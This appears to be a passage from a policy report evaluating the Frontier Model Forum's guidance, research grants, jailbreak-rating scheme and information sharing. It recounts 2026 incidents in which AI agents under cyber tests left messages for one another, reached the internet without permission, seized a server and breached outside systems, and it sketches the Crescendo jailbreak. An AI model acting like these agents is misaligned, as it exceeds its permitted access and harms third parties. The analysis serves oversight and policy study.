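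Another argument is that forums build trust and expertise before anyone needs them. Engineers who have already exchanged minor warnings know whom to call about a serious one, and their lawyers have agreed on what they may say. Ozone protection developed in a similar way. In 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and exchanging information but set no limits on specific chemicals. Anyone judging the convention in 1986 could have dismissed it as talk. In 1987 many of those governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and propellants that were damaging the ozone layer.

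It is a favourable example, however. The UN climate convention of 1992 also began with weak obligations, and global emissions kept rising for decades. A forum's early years are worth more if members use them to prepare for harder commitments, for instance by agreeing in advance what would trigger a joint response. If the forum's agenda is the same after three years, members are using "building trust" as an excuse for inaction.

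The third argument is that early standards can become law. Companies began writing frontier safety frameworks voluntarily several years ago, so legislators can now build on those instead of inventing the whole system. The House discussion draft of June 2026 would have a government office license the auditors who check the frameworks, and a congressional aide told Transformer that a later version would require companies to do what the auditors considered necessary.

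One company's voluntary step can also show that a stricter rule is affordable. In 1988 DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, volunteered to stop making them by 1999. Governments agreed in 1990 to phase them out completely by 2000, and Lyon writes that many people credited DuPont's decision with encouraging the tougher rule. DuPont also led in developing substitutes and stood to gain more than its rivals. The environmental benefit was real despite this self-interest, but the self-interest is a reason to check whether an AI company's favourite standard is one that its competitors can't meet.

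A voluntary standard can set a maximum for later regulation as well as a minimum. The same draft bill would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. If Congress copied the industry's weakest practices into federal law and blocked states from going further, the voluntary phase would have done harm. The three arguments therefore justify weak commitments as a first step, but someone has to check whether stronger ones follow.

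### Signs that would separate the two

Several events would be much more likely if a body were changing its members' conduct than if it were only protecting their reputations. Each could have another explanation, innocent or cynical, that an observer should rule out before treating the event as evidence of real coordination.

| Sign | Why it is unlikely if the body is cover | What else could explain it |
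|---|---|---|
| A member delays a profitable launch to meet the body's standard | The delay costs more than the good publicity is worth | The product wasn't ready |
| The body publishes a member's failure | It embarrasses a company that pays the body's bills | The press already had the story |
| The body suspends or expels a member | It loses a fee and admits that membership guaranteed nothing | The member was small, or a commercial nuisance to the others |
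| Some members fail a new standard when it takes effect | Members would have written the standard around what they already did | The standard is unclear |
| Members support a law that makes the standard compulsory | The purpose of cover is to avoid such a law | The law would burden smaller rivals more |

Meetings, new members, reports and statements by chief executives are not in the table, because both kinds of body would produce plenty of them.

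Dramatic signs are rare, so their absence is weak evidence. Suppose a body that works has a 20% chance of expelling a member within five years, and one that exists for cover has a 1% chance. An observer who started at even odds would become 95% confident that the body works after seeing an expulsion. Five years without one would lower that observer's confidence only from 50% to 45%, because the members of a body that works may all comply.

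The absence of more routine signs is better evidence of cover. If a body that works has a 70% chance of setting a standard that at least one member fails at first, and a body that exists for cover has a 10% chance, then finding no such failure would lower the probability that the body works from 50% to 25%. But outsiders can draw that conclusion only if someone independent checked every member on the day the standard took effect and would have reported a failure.

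## What has the Frontier Model Forum achieved?

Between July 2023 and December 2026, the Frontier Model Forum published a lot of guidance, helped pay for useful research and set up a confidential channel for warnings. There is much less evidence that any of this made its members more careful. The Forum does not appear to publish independent checks of its members' conduct, so anyone judging it has to rely on its accounts, publications, grants and public statements, and on tests that outsiders have run on its members' models.

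### Money and control

The Forum's revenue was $2 million in fiscal 2024 and $3 million in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*. It appears to have spent 55% of its budget on programmes in the first year and 61% in the second, and most of the rest went on administration. If the Forum spent everything it received in fiscal 2025, it spent about $1.8 million that year on all its work on biology, cyber threats, the security of AI systems and safety frameworks.

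Members' fees fund the Forum, so its $3 million budget averages $500,000 per member. The six members spent nearly $20 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026. The budget understates the effort because it excludes the time members' own experts contribute and most of the research grants, which come from a separate fund. Money is not the main reason the Forum has no inspectors. If a team of 15 spent two weeks at each member every two years, the visits would take 90 person-weeks a year, about two people's working time. Members could lend most of the staff, as nuclear operators do for INPO.

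Each member has one seat on the board. According to the annual report, Anthropic's representative is its head of global affairs, OpenAI's is its head of national security policy, and Google DeepMind's and Meta's also work in policy. Microsoft's is its chief responsible AI officer, and Amazon's is a director in its cloud business. People in such jobs can negotiate a joint document, but they usually can't order their company to delay a launch. INPO took its findings to chief executives, but even that did not fix the problems at Peach Bottom.

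At its launch in 2023, the Frontier Model Forum promised to establish an Advisory Board "over the coming months" to help guide its strategy, with members from varied backgrounds. The annual report doesn't mention one, and neither did the Forum's description of its governance in September 2026. This doesn't prove that the Forum broke its promise, because a board may have existed for a time. But the governance the Forum describes gives no formal role to anyone outside the member companies.

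### Did the guidance change what members do?

By September 2026, the Frontier Model Forum had listed 18 issue briefs and five technical reports. The technical reports cover how to put a frontier safety framework into practice, including how to classify risks and set thresholds, test for dangerous capabilities, choose safeguards and use outside assessors. A brief from May 2025 discusses the threshold at which a model's abilities in biology may call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. The annual report calls this threshold an "emerging industry consensus", which suggests that members largely agreed on it before the Forum wrote it down.

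The dates point the same way for frameworks in general.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its first framework |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its first framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its first framework, and companies at the Seoul summit promise to publish theirs by the next summit |
| November 2024 | The Forum publishes a brief on the components of a framework |
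| February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft and Amazon publish their first frameworks around the time of the Paris summit, and the Forum publishes a brief on thresholds |
| April to August 2025 | The Forum publishes four technical reports and the biosafety brief |
| February 2026 | The Forum publishes its report on cyber risks |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote their frameworks before the Forum had published anything on the subject. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon could have learned from the Forum's brief on the components of such frameworks, but the deadline they had accepted at Seoul is enough to explain when they published. All six companies had frameworks before the Forum's first technical report came out.

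The biosafety brief was also late. By May 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had thresholds for models that could significantly help people with limited skills or resources make biological weapons. When the Forum published its cyber report, every member already had a framework that named advanced cyber threats as a key risk, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026).

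Members have revised their frameworks since then, but it is hard to credit the Forum with the revisions. Google DeepMind added manipulation and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) to its framework, but manipulation is outside the Forum's main focus. New laws in America and Europe also gave companies reasons to revise. OpenAI's thresholds remain a weakness despite the Forum's guidance. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that OpenAI make them measurable, 17 months after the Forum's brief on thresholds and about a year after its technical report on them.

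The Forum may have influenced companies privately, which publication dates wouldn't show. It held expert meetings on biosafety every two months, and a company might have changed a draft framework after hearing how a rival ran its tests. If so, the Forum could show this by publishing an example, with the companies' permission.

Writing down existing practice also helps people outside the Forum. Smaller developers can copy the guidance, and standards committees can turn it into standards that auditors can use. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026) pointed to a project to standardise frontier AI frameworks at INCITS, an American committee for information technology standards, and said that the Forum contributes to standards efforts. If the project produces precise requirements, outsiders will be able to check companies against them, which is difficult while each company writes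 its own requirements.

### A common scale for jailbreaks

The Forum's most distinctive guidance is its scheme for rating cyber jailbreaks, published in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains that each jailbreak gets four scores from zero to three, two for severity and two for likelihood, which combine into a rating from low to critical. The score for capability gain counts only what an attacker couldn't already do with other tools, and it limits how high or low the overall rating can go. For example, a jailbreak that gets a model to flood a website with traffic would score zero for capability gain, however easy it was to use, because criminals already sell that service.

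This is a sensible way to decide which flaws to fix first, but it would be a poor way to track safety over time. As freely available models improve, the same jailbreak gives attackers less of an advantage over using those models, so its score falls. Average scores could therefore fall even if attackers had better tools and no company had improved its safeguards.

The scheme followed an early draft of Anthropic's own jailbreak severity framework, released in July. Anthropic had been developing that framework with partners in Project Glasswing, its programme that gives selected organisations early use of a powerful model for cyberdefence. Tom's Hardware found the two documents strikingly similar but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped to write the Forum's version. If Anthropic did help, it would have rated jailbreaks this way anyway, and the Forum's contribution would be to get the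 other five members to do the same. It is too early to tell whether they will. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scheme before then.

### Research grants and the virology test

The AI Safety Fund is the clearest evidence that the Forum has changed what developers do. The $12 million fund awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round, an average of about $330,000 each. In its second round, in November 2025, it awarded more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients, an average of about $470,000 each. The two rounds total a little over $9.2 million, but the Forum says it has allocated more than $10 million. The difference may be because it has also funded some researchers directly.

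Developers use the Virology Capabilities Test, one of the fund's projects. OpenAI reported results on virology questions from SecureBio, the test's developer, when it released its o3 model in April 2025. Anthropic ran the test on Claude Opus 4 the following month, and xAI, which is not a Forum member, ran it on Grok 4. Anthropic released Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than its earlier models because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. The virology test was one of many Anthropic ran before that decision, so the fund contributed some of the evidence for it.

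The contribution may have been small. The annual report doesn't give the size of SecureBio's grant, and philanthropists who supported the fund might have paid for the test if the fund hadn't existed. The test is also of limited use. A low score would reassure a developer, but a model that outscores experts needs a harder kind of study, such as a supervised trial of whether it helps novices in a laboratory. Expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions chosen to match their specialities, while o3 already scored about 44%.

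Less is known about the other grants. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts for testing whether models would help with bacterial weapons. When the annual report came out, the dataset was awaiting a review of whether it was safe to release. Recipients in the second round have had their money for only a year, too short to build a good test and get developers to adopt it.

The fund has also become less independent of the industry. The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, ran it at first, but the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund. A body that AI companies control now manages a fund for researchers who test those companies' products. A researcher hoping for another grant might hesitate to publish findings that embarrass the companies, though nothing in the fund's public record suggests that this has happened.

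### The information-sharing agreement

The Forum took 20 months from its launch to get members to sign an information-sharing agreement, in March 2025. The agreement covers vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and ways to corrupt a model's training data; threats, such as signs that someone is trying to gain unauthorised access to a model; and capabilities of concern, such as acting autonomously in dangerous ways.

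The Frontier Model Forum describes nine permitted uses of this information, all connected with safety and security. For example, a company may create artificial training examples that teach a model to resist a known attack. These limits make it safer for rivals to share, because a company that reveals a weakness doesn't want the recipient to use the details to build a better product. But the agreement is voluntary, and nothing in the description requires a member to send a warning or act on one.

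The Forum's claims about the results of its information-sharing have grown stronger. In February 2026, its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that the shared information had "supported firms' efforts" to improve safety and security. In May, the Forum said that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it still gave no figures and described none of the improvements.

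The most specific detail is that members exchanged "jailbreak repositories". A company could run every technique in a repository against its own model and repair whatever failed. If members did this for a year, it is very likely that at least one of them fixed something sooner as a result. However, companies also learn about jailbreaks from public sources. Kumari's *AI jailbreak* describes one called Crescendo, in which an attacker starts with harmless questions and gradually steers the model towards forbidden material. Microsoft described it in research in 2024, before the agreement existed. The Forum's contribution is only the fixes that members would have made later, or not at all, if they had relied on public research and private contacts.

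The channel also reaches fewer people than the Forum intended. The Forum's mandate covers governments, academics and civil society, but the channel began with the six members. In February the Forum planned a trial with other frontier developers, and in May it was still working to include them and exploring how to share information with governments. In slides for a government workshop that month, the Forum said it is "not involved in mandatory incident reporting". Outsiders got occasional news of the channel, with three updates listed on the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page in its first 15 months.

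Meserole unintentionally provided evidence of this shortfall when he testified to the House subcommittee in June 2026. He argued that the latest models' hacking abilities should have surprised no one because they were in line with forecasts made more than a year earlier. Yet policymakers had been unprepared, and he counted this as the third such surprise in three or four years, after ChatGPT and the Chinese model DeepSeek. He wrote that he had joined the Forum because he believed society would need trusted channels for the industry to inform the public and policymakers about what its models could do. By his account, those channels had not kept policymakers informed. The Forum can't make legislators pay attention, and its members also brief the government separately, so it deserves only part of the blame.

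### Did members work together against model copying?

Independent evidence supports one use of the Forum. In adversarial distillation, a company trains a "student" model on the answers of a rival's "teacher" model without permission. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists several ways to collect useful answers, such as asking the teacher to show its reasoning on hard scientific problems, to correct another model's reasoning, or to grade answers and explain the grades. Ordinary users make the same requests, so the copying is hard to spot. Meserole told the subcommittee that the information needed to counter it is spread across many companies, so there is a real case for pooling it.

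In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect Chinese attempts to copy their models. Two days later, *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, praised the companies for having "announced" a plan to detect Chinese copying and report on it publicly. That made the arrangement sound more official and ambitious than Bloomberg's opening account did.

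Meserole claimed less under oath. He said that antitrust law had made the Forum cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that members had "not had a conversation about how to counter it" (transcript in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, Hendrix, 2026). The report that members cooperated on detection is therefore probably true, but the stronger claim that they worked together through the Forum to stop the copying was false as of June. No public evidence shows that the cooperation has blocked any attempt.

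Distillation is a safety problem as well as a commercial one. The student model can acquire the teacher model's skill at writing attack code without learning to refuse dangerous requests, and if its developer publishes the weights, anyone can use it. Distillation also lets a competitor catch up cheaply. Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, told a Senate committee that people largely accept one form of the practice, provided the researchers are not building a commercial rival. That condition concerns competition, and an academic who released a copied model without safeguards could do as much damage as a company.

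The evidence fits the explanation that companies share most readily where safety and profit coincide. Distillation is the best-documented subject of cooperation between named members, and Meserole made it one of the main themes of his testimony, writing that efforts to secure critical infrastructure would be "ineffective" without action on it. By contrast, there is no public example of a member using the Forum to coordinate a step that cost it sales. The repeated-game model predicts the same pattern.

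However, distillation was also the subject newspapers were most likely to cover, since it involved Chinese companies and three famous rivals. Members may have exchanged hundreds of jailbreaks that no journalist heard about. If the Forum published how many warnings fell into each of its three categories, and how many concerned distillation, outsiders could see whether this commercial subject dominates.

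Even on distillation, the Forum may be unable to do enough. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the think tank IAPS, argues that industry defences are necessary but insufficient. It also recommends government action, including export controls, because copying models at scale takes a lot of computing power.

### How well do members' safeguards hold up?

If members were learning fully from each other, a defence that worked at one company would soon appear at the rest. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI measured the cost of reliably jailbreaking each of four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 each broke for under $300.

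Google is a founding member of the Forum, and the agreement had been in force for 16 months. FAR.AI's published minimum standard for safeguards contains only defences that developers already use, so the gap was not due to a lack of known methods. The comparison is a little unfair to Google because its model was older than Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Adding a safeguard can cost money and annoy legitimate users, so Google may have known about the defences and decided against them. If so, the sharing worked without changing Google's conduct.

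More recent results are better but still differ between members. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. In November 2026 tests, the rate for requests about chemical weapons was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 would succeed at least once about 25% of the time against OpenAI's model and 69% of the time against Google's.

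These tests show that Forum members could still have improved a lot by copying each other's best practice. They can't show what effect the Forum had, since Google's safeguards might have been even weaker without it.

### Critics and the Forum's defence

Much of the criticism that applies to the Forum is aimed at voluntary arrangements in general. At the June hearing, Representative Delia Ramirez called for rules with legal consequences instead of voluntary pledges. Her colleague Seth Magaziner was glad that Anthropic had let defenders use its Mythos model before a wider release, but asked what would have stopped a less careful company from selling such a model to the highest bidder. The Forum could not have stopped such a sale. After the summer's incidents, *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026), from the campaign group Public Citizen, blamed the lack of binding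 federal standards for putting people in unnecessary danger.

Mythos is also awkward for the Forum because Anthropic organised the early access itself, through Project Glasswing. OpenAI runs a similar programme. Meserole cited both as good examples of AI companies helping defenders, and they are, but they also show that companies can do important safety work without the Forum.

The Forum's best defence is that it began preparing before the danger was obvious. It had working groups, a legal agreement and a secure channel in place by the time models became good at hacking. Meserole argued that building on such relationships is faster than creating new institutions. This is plausible, and an emergency would be a bad time to start negotiating confidentiality terms. He also advised that channels aim for useful signals rather than a high volume of messages. That is a fair reason not to judge the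 Forum by how many warnings it carries, but it doesn't explain why the Forum has never described one that helped.

By its own mandates, the Forum has done reasonably well. It has published practical guidance, supported research that developers use, and built a working information exchange between its members, though it has done much less to share information with governments and the public. It has only $3 million a year and no legal authority, but its members, who include the richest AI developers in the world, chose these limits.

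### The score on the four tests

| Test | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Additionality | Some gain through research, not shown for guidance or information sharing | Moderate for research, low for the rest |
| Adequacy | Fail | Fairly high |
| Verifiability | Fail | High |
| Net effect | Probably a small benefit | Low |

The virology test is the strongest evidence that the Forum has achieved something that would not have happened without it, because developers inside and outside the Forum have used the test. Information sharing may have done more good than the research, but outsiders have only the Forum's own account of it. The published guidance probably changed members' conduct least, since they had usually adopted the main practices before the Forum recommended them.

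The Forum fails on adequacy even if its private work is judged generously. Full cooperation would spread effective safeguards to all members, bring in other developers and commit everyone to precautions that cost money. A jailbreak that needed few resources still worked on a founding member's model in July 2026, other developers had not joined the exchange by May, and the Forum can't make a member delay a release. The Forum seems unlikely to have achieved even half of what was possible. This verdict would change only if the confidential channel had prevented far more harm than the public record suggests.

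Verifiability is the easiest test to score. The Forum's accounts and grants are public, and outsiders can evaluate members' models, but they can't trace an improvement back to the Forum. No auditor or government agency has publicly confirmed the Forum's most important claim, that shared information led to better safeguards.

The Forum's net effect depends mostly on whether it has displaced stronger rules, and there is little sign that it has. California and New York passed laws on frontier AI while the Forum existed, and Illinois legislators approved compulsory third-party audits in 2026. The Forum also publishes most of its guidance for free, which helps smaller competitors, although they don't receive the confidential warnings. But the benefits that outsiders can confirm are small, and losing even one good law because legislators trusted the Forum would outweigh them.

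## Did coordination work in the incidents of 2026?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum when it set up its confidential channel in March 2025. In 2026 each had at least one case of AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks with little supervision) accessing external computer systems without permission. These cases are a useful test of the channel because the companies had something serious to warn each other about, and outsiders can partly reconstruct when the companies knew about it.

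### Who knew what, and when

The table lists the cases in the order in which they began, as far as the dates are known.

| Case | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to victim or government | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July (one not yet reached by 30 July) | 30 July, by Anthropic |
| Google | May | Unclear | Unclear | September, when Google confirmed a press report |
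| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, by Australia's prime minister |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Meta (August) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The only firm date for Meta's case is August, and it is unclear whether the tests took place then. The other cases show in more detail how the time was spent.

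| Case | From event to discovery | From discovery to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's earliest breach | At least 84 days | 3 days |
| Medicare portal | Up to 55 days | At least 29 days |
| Hugging Face | 9 days | Less than a day |

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives the widely reported time between the Medicare breach and OpenAI's email. That count runs from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email, and in a single time zone the gap is 83 days. Anthropic's earliest victim waited slightly longer, but Anthropic didn't know about the breach for nearly all of that time. OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for about a month before it told the Australian government.

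#### Hugging Face

OpenAI had signs of trouble well before the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed around 26 May that agents were leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test could continue. On 5 July they found that agents had taken control of an internal software server. The next day OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the server's software, and on 7 July the tests resumed. The attack began four days later.

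The people responsible for detecting incidents did not yet understand the importance of the agents' messages, so OpenAI could not warn its rivals about them. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The technical report dates this to 17 July, while Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates it to 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had saved, and contacted Hugging Face again to have them cancelled. Hugging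 Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, and the companies realised they were investigating the same attack.

#### The Medicare portal

The portal publishes statistics about Australia's public health insurance and is separate from the systems that hold patients' claims. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing old training and test runs after the Hugging Face attack, and recorded it internally by 12 August. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November to reconstruct what followed.

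OpenAI sent its notice on 10 September to an address where Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, receives security tip-offs from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day and began work on the message the following afternoon. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear of the breach until 19 September.

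OpenAI had earlier chances to use a better route. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September, but they did not discuss the breach, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays reporting by the Guardian. Altman may not have known about it. The government was also slow, and an agreed contact available at all hours would have saved at least a day and probably more. A safety body could keep a list of such contacts at almost no cost.

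Some officials were also wary of publicity. On 18 September the head of information security at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. OpenAI therefore cannot be blamed for all of the delay between the email and the prime minister's announcement.

### Could one developer's warning have spared another?

Anthropic's response to the Hugging Face attack is the best evidence that coordination could work. Two days after OpenAI's public disclosure, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day it had found three breaches that had gone unnoticed since as early as April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) credits OpenAI's disclosure with prompting the review. The technical causes differed, since Anthropic's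 tests had internet access by mistake and OpenAI's did not, but a general warning was enough to lead Anthropic to its own breaches.

Anthropic found all its breaches three days after OpenAI's disclosure. If it had reacted as quickly to an earlier warning, it would have found any breaches that had already happened sooner:

- by 15 days, if OpenAI had warned it on 6 July, when it told JFrog about the software flaw
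- by 24 days, if the warning had followed the alert of 27 June
- by 56 days, if it had followed the first observations on 26 May

A warning in May would have come too late to prevent a breach in April. It might have prevented the later ones, but Anthropic has not published their dates. It would also have let victims limit the damage sooner. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything wrong. In the most serious case, Claude obtained credentials and accessed a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data.

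If Anthropic had spotted its first breach in April, it could also have warned the other developers that models under test were attacking real companies. The warning would have come before Google's case in May and more than two months before OpenAI's staff decided that their own test could continue. The staff might have taken the alert more seriously if they had known of a real victim elsewhere. Anthropic missed the breach because it had not checked its own records closely enough.

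### The evaluator they shared

Irregular, a security company that AI developers hire to test their models, provided the test environment in all three of Anthropic's breaches. It was also the outside evaluator in Google's and Meta's cases. Anthropic blames the accidental internet access on a misunderstanding with Irregular, and says neither company knew about it until the July review. The same misunderstanding may not explain Google's and Meta's cases. OpenAI's two cases arose in its own training and testing.

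When developers share an evaluator, accidents become less frequent, but each one affects all of them. Suppose each evaluator has a 5% chance per year of mistakenly leaving its clients' tests connected to the internet. If three developers use three different evaluators, the chance that at least one developer is exposed is about 14%, and the chance that all three are is 1 in 8,000. If they share an evaluator, both chances are 5%. The risk of exposing every developer at once is a drawback of the shared auditor that Alaga and Schuett suggested for coordinated pauses, although an auditor that only reads records would be less dangerous than one that runs powerful models in its own test environment.

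A shared evaluator is also well placed to pass on a warning. After Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, Irregular could have told all its clients to check their network connections without revealing whose tests had gone wrong. Whether it did is not public. Evaluators usually promise their clients confidentiality, so contracts may need to permit such warnings explicitly.

By 30 July other developers no longer needed a private message, because Anthropic had publicly named Irregular and urged them to review their own tests. If Meta ran its tests after that, it had the information it needed to prevent the accident. Google's accident had already happened, but Google also had reason to check its tests with Irregular. It publicly confirmed the accident in September, after a press report, but it may have found the problem promptly and told the victim in private.

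### Did the Forum's agreement cover such a warning?

The agreement covered most of what the companies needed to tell each other. Its capabilities of concern include dangerous autonomous behaviour, and a model that attacks a real company during a test is a clear example. A mistake in an evaluator's network settings is a less clear example because the flaw is in the test rather than the model, but a member could reasonably have reported it as a vulnerability. The agreement allowed members to share these warnings but did not require them to.

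Many of the organizations that needed to know, including Hugging Face, JFrog, Irregular and Services Australia, were also not members, so they would have learned nothing directly from even a perfect exchange among the six companies.

There is no public evidence that any developer warned another about these incidents through the Forum, either before or after they became public.

#### Confidential sharing

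The channel is private, so a lack of public evidence doesn't prove that nobody used it. But Anthropic's dates make an effective early warning unlikely. If OpenAI did use the channel in June or early July, Anthropic either ignored the message or found it too vague to prompt a search that later took two days. Members could have exchanged useful details after 21 July without leaving a public trace. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported public calls on 24 July for a fuller account of the attack. Executives with a good private source would have had less need to ask in public, though not every AI executive works for a Forum member.

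#### Late discovery

Companies were silent before 20 July mostly because they hadn't noticed the incidents. Late discovery explains nearly all of Anthropic's delay and up to 55 days of the Medicare delay. But late discovery is also a failure, and a safety body could have tried to prevent it by getting its members to check test records regularly. Anthropic's review took two days once it started.

#### Legal caution and the missing month

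OpenAI had found the Medicare breach by 12 August, so its silence until 10 September needs another explanation. The company has said it wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). That was a reasonable aim, but waiting did not make its email to Services Australia accurate. In the email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to credentials, but its later statement, reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

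Fear of legal trouble may have contributed. The Guardian reported that OpenAI's legal team helped prepare the email. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the Australian government's review of the incident recommended exploring limits on how officials can use information that companies disclose about incidents. Such limits make sense only if companies might otherwise withhold that information.

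But Anthropic faced similar risks when it found its breaches on a Friday, and the following Monday it notified the two victims it could reach. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, although by then Hugging Face had gone public about the incident and was likely to identify the source anyway. Antitrust law is an even weaker excuse, because it doesn't stop a company from telling a victim.

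A more ordinary explanation fits better. OpenAI was searching through billions of runs, the breach looked minor (Services Australia also rated its impact as low), and the company had no adequate procedure for deciding whom to tell and how soon. The prime minister said Altman had acknowledged that OpenAI's protocols "were not up to scratch". OpenAI's quicker report to JFrog supports this explanation. Software companies have long been used to reporting a flaw to the company that can fix it, and OpenAI told JFrog within a day of finding the damage. It had no comparable habit of reporting that its own model had broken into a system. OpenAI also had more to gain from telling JFrog, since it needed the flaw fixed.

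OpenAI published a reporting framework on 16 September, but Tom's Hardware notes that cases affecting third parties go on its "Slow Track". The company says it will publish an initial notice in these cases as soon as possible. Delaying a full public report can be sensible while a victim repairs its systems, provided the company tells the victim at once. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information", and would now notify affected parties immediately. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) also reports that he supported compulsory reporting of breaches.

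### What passed between companies afterwards

OpenAI and Hugging Face cooperated quickly once they had identified each other. They investigated the attack together, and OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to a programme that lets defenders use its models for security work. In updates to its disclosure, OpenAI (2026) reported that agents had also used accounts on four other services during the attack. It promised to keep notifying service owners directly. OpenAI also worked with JFrog to test fixes to the software.

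Rival developers learned a lot from what OpenAI published. It presented findings at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August and released a 37-page technical report on 26 August. Publication was slower than a private warning would have been, but it also reached Irregular, smaller developers and anyone else running similar tests. Secrecy would have been justified for software flaws that JFrog had not yet fixed, but not for the basic advice to check whether tests could reach the internet.

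The non-profit research groups METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis the same day. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period covers the attack but not the alert of 27 June, the discovery on 5 July or the contacts with Hugging Face after 16 July. The outside investigators could study how the agents behaved, but the public information on whether OpenAI should have warned someone sooner comes mostly from OpenAI.

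Anthropic investigated its breaches with Irregular and discussed with METR a separate review that would give METR access to all the transcripts. It also promised to publish a lightly redacted transcript of one incident. If METR studies both companies' incidents in detail, it may notice common weaknesses that neither company could see alone. The companies could use those findings only if they let METR share lessons between clients.

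It is unclear whether the incidents prompted the safety talks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google held in late summer, or whether the companies exchanged any test records during the talks. OpenAI and Anthropic had gone further in 2025, when they ran their own safety tests on each other's released models and published the results. Repeating that exercise would not have caught the failures of 2026, which involved unreleased models or test environments that outsiders could not see. To catch such failures, each company would have to let a rival's security staff, or an evaluator they both trusted, inspect the environment before a test began and read the network logs afterwards.

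## Would the newer proposals do better?

Giving one evaluator access to every developer's test environment would take an organisation with money, staff and authority. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed one in July 2026, when he still ran Google's AI work. He wanted the United States to create a standards body that would test the most powerful models before release and, according to Constantin (2026), *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, slow the industry if necessary. That article appeared on 14 July, two days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems, so the proposal was not a reaction to the attack.

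Hassabis wrote that funding would have to be "substantial and likely mostly come from industry", according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026). The money would pay for expert staff and computing power for large-scale tests.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic took up the idea quickly. Their working group had met several times since July, most recently in the week before 14 September, according to etnet's *Anthropic, OpenAI and Google Plan to Set Up an AI Safety Standards Body* (2026). On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that the three companies were working on a self-regulatory body based on Hassabis's proposal, which is the best first-hand evidence that the project exists. The body's name, functions and planned launch by early 2027 come from people who spoke anonymously to The Information.

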